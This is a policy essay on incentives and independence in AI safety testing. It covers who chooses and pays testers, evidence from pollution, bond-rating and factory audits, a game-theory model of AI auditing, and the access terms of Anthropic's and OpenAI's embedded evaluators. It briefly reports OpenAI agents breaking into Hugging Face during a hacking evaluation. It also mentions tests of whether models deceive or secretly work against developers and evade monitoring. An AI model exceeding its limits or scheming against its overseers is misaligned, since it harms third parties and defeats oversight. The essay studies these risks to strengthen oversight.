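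Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to give developers a larger stake in preventing catastrophes by awarding punitive damages for near misses. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that changes to tort law could overcome the problem of damages too large to enforce. A developer might pay heavily for a small cyberattack if the same flaw could have led to a disastrous one. In another post for the institute, Weil accepts that this won't work for risks that give no warning. Punitive damages would therefore mainly strengthen the case for testing dangers that first appear on a small scale.

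### Evidence that incentives have changed

Some people in the field argue that the incidents of 2026 sharply raised the commercial value of safety. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July evaluation of their hacking skills. The incident gave every developer a concrete reason to test whether its agents stay within their limits, but it is less clear that it gave them a reason to test for very different harms.

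The best evidence would be spending on tests for each risk before and after the incident, ideally including what developers gave up by delaying releases. Researchers could compare spending on the risks the incident drew attention to with spending on other risks. If both rose by the same amount, growing budgets or more capable models might explain it. If spending rose mainly on tests of agents that exceed their instructions, the incident probably had an effect, though perhaps a narrow one. System cards don't normally give these figures.

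It would also help to know whether the change lasts, and whether developers pay for deeper tests that neither customers nor regulators demand. If a company's valuation fell by more than the direct cost of an incident and stayed down, that would show that investors had increased what the company stands to lose. Even then, developers might not respond much. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes safety spending on rare, extreme losses as probably inelastic, meaning it changes little when the amount at stake changes. Owners also can't lose more than the whole company through damage to its reputation or value. A larger private stake would therefore narrow the gap between their loss and the harm from a $5 trillion disaster, but not close it.

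### Why the gap does not settle who should test

If private buyers won't pay for a valuable test, a government has options besides choosing and running it. It could require developers to buy the test, make them carry insurance or change what they would owe after a disaster. Friedman proposes that when one developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it caused, the others should cover the remainder in proportion to how risky they are. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools and agree to outside audits. He concedes that the scheme depends on courts holding the developer that caused the catastrophe liable, because the others would cover only what it owed and couldn't pay.

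A public body can count everyone's losses, but it still has to know which tests would reduce them. The illustrative $2 million test was worth funding because it lowered the risk by 0.1 point. If it lowered the risk by only 0.001 point, it would be worth $1 million to society, half what the test cost. Friedman points out that developers generally know more about their models than regulators do and have more resources. A rule may also be out of date by the time officials have written it.

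Ball thinks government is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, but he would rather it license private auditors than have officials do the auditing. He doubts an agency could provide the pay, computing power and speed the work requires, and says staff at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over powerful new models. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, so he had an interest in how government would oversee the company. Still, limits on public pay and purchasing are a real difficulty, and a body can't run tests it has no money for, however valuable they are.

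Public bodies may also leave out some losses. Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister, argues in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that existing institutions are likely to under-invest in reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because the benefits go to other countries and future generations. If a country's citizens would bear a tenth of the $100 billion disaster, a government that counted only their losses would value the first test at $10 million instead of $100 million. It would still pay $2 million for the test, but it would reject a $15 million test that was worth buying for the world as a whole.

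A public programme may achieve little by paying for a useful test that a developer would otherwise have funded itself. If it pays for the $2 million reliability test, the main result is that taxpayers save the developer $2 million.

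## Does it matter if the tested company chooses and pays the tester?

A developer that chooses to buy an outside test usually also picks the tester, and it may control whether anyone else sees the result. It can make a model look safer than it is by giving more work to testers who report favourably, searching for a lenient tester or keeping bad results to itself. None of these methods requires a bribe, and some work even when every tester is honest.

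### Repeat business, shopping and silence

Suppose a developer's future contracts are worth $3 million in profit to a testing firm, and the developer would go elsewhere after a harsh report. A false report, if exposed, would cost the firm $20 million in lost work from other clients. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost of a false report is $2 million, so a firm that cared only about money would write one. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost rises to $4 million, and the same firm would report honestly. Most testers care about more than money, but the same pressure can affect small judgements, such as whether to count a borderline answer as a failure.

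A developer can shop for a good result even when every tester is honest. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and each test gives the right verdict 80% of the time. A developer could commission one test and publish it if the model passes, or commission three from different firms and publish the most favorable result. The table assumes that the three firms' mistakes are unrelated.

| | One test | Best of three |
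|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model gets a published pass | 20% | 49% |
| Chance that a safe model gets a published pass | 80% | 99% |
| Share of published passes that belong to dangerous models | 20% | 33% |

The reader sees one passing report in both cases and can't tell the cases apart. If the developer had to publish all three results, a reader who saw one pass and two failures would put the chance that the model was dangerous at 80%. A developer can also mislead readers with scores by publishing only the lowest. If a model's true danger score is 50 and honest results vary around it with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, the lowest of three results will average about 41.5. The developer gains less if all three firms use the same method, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

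Requiring developers to disclose every test they commission would deal with this kind of shopping, but it would do little to stop a developer from choosing a tester it has learned is lenient. If one firm wrongly passes 40% of dangerous models and its rivals wrongly pass 20%, a developer with a dangerous model can double its chance of passing by choosing that firm, even if it commissions only one test and discloses it. Other firms will notice who gets the work, which gives them a reason to become lenient too.

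The developer can also commission tests of ten risks and publish the results for only eight. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information is rarely detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most thorough test of changing these incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

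These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

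The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
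- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

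| | Plant chose and paid | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

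The improvement appeared within the same audit firms, so better auditors do not explain it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. These firms apparently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so more often when they had a financial incentive to.

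About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly rose.

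Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to be penalised. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% above the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

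Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor, or the payment, away from the plant. Other parts of the reform may have contributed. Auditors reported markedly more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at comparison plants after a back-check on one of their clients.

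Duflo and colleagues argue that the four parts depend on each other. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks would also be less effective if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. A reformer who copied only the central pool would have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports. The results may also fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

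### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit-rating agencies provide evidence on what happens when the payer changes. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and can charge either the investors who buy them or the company that issues them. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers.

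Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise. In their own summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year. The increase appeared only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, because they were likely to bring higher fees or their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

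The result is good evidence that the payer affected the ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P could have been too strict when investors paid. Changing who pays may also replace one bias with another, because investors don't always want strict ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Financial rules require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so these investors benefit when a risky, high-yield bond gets a good rating.

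The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that charging issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having government sponsor the ratings. It points out that securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008 and 2009. So the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order. But an agency that rated every security one step too high would also get the order right, and investors who relied on its ratings would take on too much risk.

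The pressure inside a rating agency depends on more than who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Both teams had the same employer and clients, so separating staff who judge from staff who sell may help even if the client still pays.

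Factory audits come closer to separating the effect of paying the tester from the effect of choosing it. Clothing, electronics and toy brands use auditors to check whether their suppliers employ children, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) uses one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether it or the supplier would pay. Interviews suggested that brands did not decide who paid based on a factory's record or its managers' attitude.

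The same researchers, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), report that audits found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did. Suppliers in this study had much less freedom to shop for an auditor than plants in Gujarat, so payment may matter even when the tested company doesn't control the arrangement. The evidence is weaker, though, because nobody rechecked the factories. The researchers counted the violations that auditors reported, which may differ from the violations that existed. They also compared each factory with itself over time, so the result can't be explained by supplier-paid audits taking place at better factories, but a factory might have improved between audits.

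Audits also found fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted this, partly because auditors may grow friendly with managers and partly because they tend to look for the same problems they found last time. Changing who pays the auditors would fix neither cause. Better-trained teams found more violations, which suggests that auditors miss some violations because they lack skill, not because of who pays them.

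### What should an auditor be paid for?

If someone other than the tested company pays the auditor, that payer must still decide what to reward. One option that might tempt a government, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch, fails in the game-theory model of AI auditing in *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024).

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must use an auditor. Each auditor first decides whether to be thorough, and being thorough costs it one unit of profit. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, and a careless one never does. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to take safety precautions. An unsafe company develops its product faster and usually beats a safe rival to market, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If an auditor catches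 an unsafe company, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

The government can't see which auditors are thorough. It can pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova calls an adversarial incentive. Or it can pay every auditor and take the money back from any that pass an unsafe company, which he calls a vigilant incentive. The table gives an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

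| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail with the companies in the last row because these companies adjust to their auditor. If a thorough auditor depends on bounties, the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses money. It does better by becoming careless, and the companies then go back to being unsafe.

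With the vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor earns 0.2 for keeping the same companies safe, while the careless one must return its payment. Being thorough is more profitable than being careless as long as the payment exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *q*²), where *d* is the extra cost of being thorough and *q* is the careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. With *d* at 1 and *q* at zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If careless auditors caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because they would keep it more often.

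The first two rows show where the vigilant incentive can fail. If companies have become safe out of habit, a careless auditor keeps the full payment of 1.2, so auditors gradually become careless and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even thorough auditors usually lose the payment and give up. A larger payment would keep more auditors thorough, but they might then slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. Mixing the two incentives is also risky. The simulated auditing system still worked when bounties made up 10% of the money, but it became unstable at 20%.

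The government also has to monitor AI companies itself to find out when an auditor has missed something. Bova doesn't model collusion, so the results don't show how often a developer could buy a favourable report. They do show that auditing can collapse without corruption if careful work costs more than it earns. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided the problem with bounties because it rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check, whether the plant turned out to be clean or dirty.

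### Would AI testers behave the same way?

New audit laws let some developers hire their own auditor, so it matters how well these findings apply to AI. The table compares the conditions under which testers work.

| | Gujarat plants | Bonds | Factories | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could show that the tester was wrong | A second reading days later | Defaults, often years later | A second inspection | A second test with the same access, or an incident |
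| Standard | Legal limit for each pollutant | Scale of grades | Checklist of violations | Unsettled for many risks |
| Possible clients | Hundreds in the two regions | Many issuers | Thousands in the study | A few developers |

Methods for testing AI models are unsettled. Two laboratories that test the same water sample should get similar readings, but two teams that test the same model may honestly disagree because one had three weeks and the other three days, or because one wrote better prompts. The more results vary, the more a developer can gain by commissioning several tests and publishing the most favorable one. Doing so is also harder to catch, because readers have less reason to suspect dishonesty when a later test contradicts the published one.

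Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also be harder to copy, because an AI tester could lose money for finding a real danger that the back-checker had missed. A common procedure would make comparisons fairer, but it would give testers a reason to stop looking once they had completed it and developers a fixed target to train for.

The small number of developers makes each client more valuable to a testing firm. In Gujarat, one audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost a client lost about a fifteenth of its work. A testing firm with four AI developers as clients would lose a quarter. Bova's results suggest another problem with having few developers, because cutting the number of AI companies from 50 to 10 made their behaviour more erratic and weakened the effect of the vigilant incentive, though cutting the number of auditors made no difference.

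Assigning testers at random would be hard when few have the right skills and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other complex fields and suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year. That would save time, but the factory audits give a reason to worry about long relationships between auditors and the companies they audit.

AI testing has some advantages over the older industries. Several of its best-known testers, such as METR, are nonprofits or government bodies that don't depend on developers' fees. They don't sell reports below cost as Gujarat's auditors did, and they could lose donors or influence if they became known for being lenient. A developer may have leverage over them because it controls access to its models, but it can't reward them with a larger contract. The evidence from older industries applies most directly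 to commercial firms that a developer hires repeatedly.

Plant auditors in Gujarat also had to send their reports to the regulator, whereas an AI developer may be able to keep an unwelcome report private. False reports could therefore be rarer in AI than in Gujarat, but the published reports could still mislead because unwelcome ones are missing. This makes the 29% rate of false reports a poor forecast for AI. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply to AI than its size, because testers in three quite different industries were more lenient towards the party that paid them.

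### Can reputation keep testers honest?

A developer that wants to reassure a government or a bank gains little from hiring a firm known to pass everything, so it might pay extra for one with a reputation for being strict. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. They also expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, and AI testing is one. Bova suggests that AI companies may want prestigious auditors to help them win users' trust.

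Professional rules could help in similar ways. A profession can train its members, set out how they should do the work and expel those who falsify it. The better results from trained factory auditors support the case for training. A common code might also make it easier for a tester to refuse a client's request, because any other member of the profession would have to refuse it too.

But rules and reputation both depend on someone discovering inaccurate reports. Gujarat already required auditors to have qualifications, limited how long they could serve a plant, and could take away their certificates. Auditors still filed false reports on a large scale because hardly anyone checked them. Duflo and colleagues add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reporting reliably accurate without regulatory oversight.

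In the earlier example, a firm with $3 million of future business at stake had enough reason to be honest when a false report had a 20% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost the firm $20 million. If the chance were 1%, the loss would have to exceed $300 million, which may be more than the whole firm is worth. Reputation should therefore work reasonably well for qualities that users can soon check, such as whether a model writes working code. It gives much less protection when a test concerns a rare disaster, because a tester could be wrong for years before anything happened.

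### Measuring the effect in AI

The three published counts of AI evaluations can't measure payer bias, because none compares similar tests that differ only in who chose or paid the tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for standard terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. It bases its case for distrusting companies that check their own work on the record of other industries.

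Researchers could measure the effect directly. They could train a known fault into some copies of a downloadable AI model and hire firms to test the copies. They would tell a random half of the firms that the developer will choose who gets the next contract, and the other half that a neutral body will. Because the researchers would know which copies were faulty, they wouldn't need the field to agree on how to measure danger in general.

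If the two groups wrongly passed 29% and 6% of faulty models, close to the rates of false reporting in Gujarat, a standard calculation suggests that about 40 tests of faulty models in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were half as large, each group would need about 210 tests. There are few specialised testing firms, so each would have to test many models and might guess that it was part of an experiment. A firm that guessed correctly would have good reason to be strict whoever was paying, and the study would then underestimate the bias.

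## What can outside evaluators choose when the developer controls access?

Evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the developer can influence which tests they choose without paying them or forbidding any subject. The developer decides which version of the model they get, which records they can read, how much computing power they can use, how long they have and what they can publish.

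### How access narrows the choice

Each kind of access makes some questions possible to investigate.

| What the evaluator has | A question it can investigate |
|---|---|
| The public product | Does the model give biased answers to ordinary users? |
| The unreleased model | What could people do with it after release? |
| The model with its safeguards switched off | What could they do if the safeguards failed? |
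| The model's written reasoning | Does it plan to deceive the people it works for? |
| Training data and earlier versions | Did training reward bad behaviour? |
| Logs of the company's own use | Has the model already misbehaved inside the company? |
| Conversations with staff | What has the evaluator not thought to ask? |

The version an evaluator tests matters because developers keep changing a model until they release it. The group that later became METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. It concluded that it could not reliably judge the released model's dangerous capabilities without testing the final version and training it further itself. OpenAI describes its later work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories use their own methods. For GPT-5, however, the company coordinated outside assessments across the main risk areas, so the laboratories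 probably had more say over their methods than over which risks they tested.

Short deadlines and usage limits can rule out a test that the developer would otherwise allow. In July 2026, testers said they sometimes had days to study a model before release when they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Suppose a full test has 200 tasks, and the model must attempt each one ten times because its performance varies. With a limit of 100 attempts a day and five days of access, the evaluator can run only 500 of the 2,000 attempts. It can drop most of the tasks and leave parts of the risk untested, or run each task two or three times and get a much less certain result.

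Short deadlines also favour existing tests, and new ones can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators face short deadlines and limited connections because developers grant access voluntarily. Evaluators "have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. An evaluator in this position might avoid a subject that would annoy the developer, and nobody outside would know it had considered the subject.

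Access just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports his point. An evaluator needs to see training runs and the company's own use of its models to investigate such harm. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer.

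Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show its evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public facts about how they used and monitored AI. METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public facts. It was free to reach its own conclusions, but readers could check only the parts of its argument that the companies had cleared.

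### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It asks for expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. By independence, it means that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations.

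Only METR has all the access and freedom that Anthropic describes. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

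SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic chose both the subject and the argument SecureBio examines. SecureBio may find a flaw in that argument, but a danger the chapter omits could easily fall outside the review. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

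The six METR employees in the third tier have company computers and desks. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, which suggests that it can choose its subjects within those areas. It would struggle to pursue a question that depended on the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, also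 because of the risk of leaks.

These terms resulted from negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, it counted five redactions and judged each one. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, but METR thought one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR concluded that publishing the hidden passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having to trust the company that made the redactions.

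In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. Evaluators therefore don't always lose access when they criticize a developer, though one case can't show that they never do.

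The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is different because Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards, led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own test of independence rules out financial dependence, so whether Faculty meets it depends largely on how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic.

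### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI began planning its programme by stating what it wanted outsiders to examine. In September it named four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

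Much of the detail comes from the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms alongside OpenAI's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices.

| Assessor | General subject | How far the assessor can choose | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Tests four agreed claims | Two reports |
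| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and later its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run | Findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Reviews the scope and quality of existing tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Appears to follow OpenAI's research needs | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

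All four evaluators can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. OpenAI seems to have set the overall scope of the work and negotiated the rest. METR has the most freedom within its scope, since it can decide what to look for in the training run and change its searches as it learns more, but it can't choose to examine a different run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

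Goodfire's project is hard to call an independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The project may still make the models safer, and a developer could reasonably prefer a useful repair to another report. But the public learns less from a repair than from an assessment of whether it worked.

Apollo has six people and four months, and its terms for publishing are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

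A separate rule covers what employees tell the assessors. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, perhaps by finding the warning in the records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, but it also makes events that left no written trace the hardest to report.

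### What happened to employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The November agreements don't go that far. OpenAI does provide some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without clearing it first. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

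Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the same programme that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. METR had proposed private staff interviews in October, presumably for a similar reason. An evaluator that can speak only to people the company has selected will mostly hear about problems the company already knows about.

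OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz's middle position fits the evidence. He welcomes the work because OpenAI picked credible partners and let them in voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government, and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September.

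Anthropic doesn't treat every evaluator better than OpenAI does. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything, whereas OpenAI can't block Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable. The sharpest contrast is between METR's two arrangements, since METR can work across one company roughly as that company's own risk staff do but must work within a single training run at the other.

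### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before OpenAI announced its agreements, it dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them connected their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

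Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied leaking any and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement in full. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the three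 had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't reveal without exposing the same information again, or it may have punished people for being frank with an evaluator. Either way, other staff could become less willing to talk, because they can't tell how much is safe to say if they don't know what the three did wrong. The open letter warned of this chilling effect. An approved list may reassure the people on it that they are allowed to talk, but it gives everyone else a reason to stay quiet.

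Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and METR was one of the four assessors in November. After reading the terms, Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise, and that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee and aren't just "hired to do a specific job".

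### Common terms and uninvited research

OpenAI offered its four assessors quite different amounts of time and access. A developer can do this partly because each evaluator negotiates alone. If one refuses to work without access to internal records, the developer can invite another that asks for less, which is a milder form of shopping for a lenient tester.

Evaluators could resist developers' control over access by agreeing among themselves on terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to it. The three subjects depend on each other because an independent evaluator with poor access can report honestly on very little, and readers may place too much confidence in an evaluator with excellent access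 if it can't describe its limits.

A common standard gives an evaluator a reason to refuse poor terms that doesn't sound like a personal complaint, and it lets readers compare what the evaluator received with what it should have had. But it doesn't force a developer to agree. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, had published detailed proposals, yet it accepted a narrower project at OpenAI than it wanted. If it had refused on principle, it would have learned nothing about the training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

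Some researchers test the public product without negotiating with the company. They can study anything that ordinary access allows, and the company can't cut anything from their report. But a safety test requires trying to get past safeguards, which the company's terms of use may forbid. The company could suspend a researcher's account halfway through the study or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and that developers protect these researchers from losing their accounts. Since a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime looks much like a criminal, a trusted outside body such as a university could vet applicants, and researchers could appeal if the company suspended their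 accounts.

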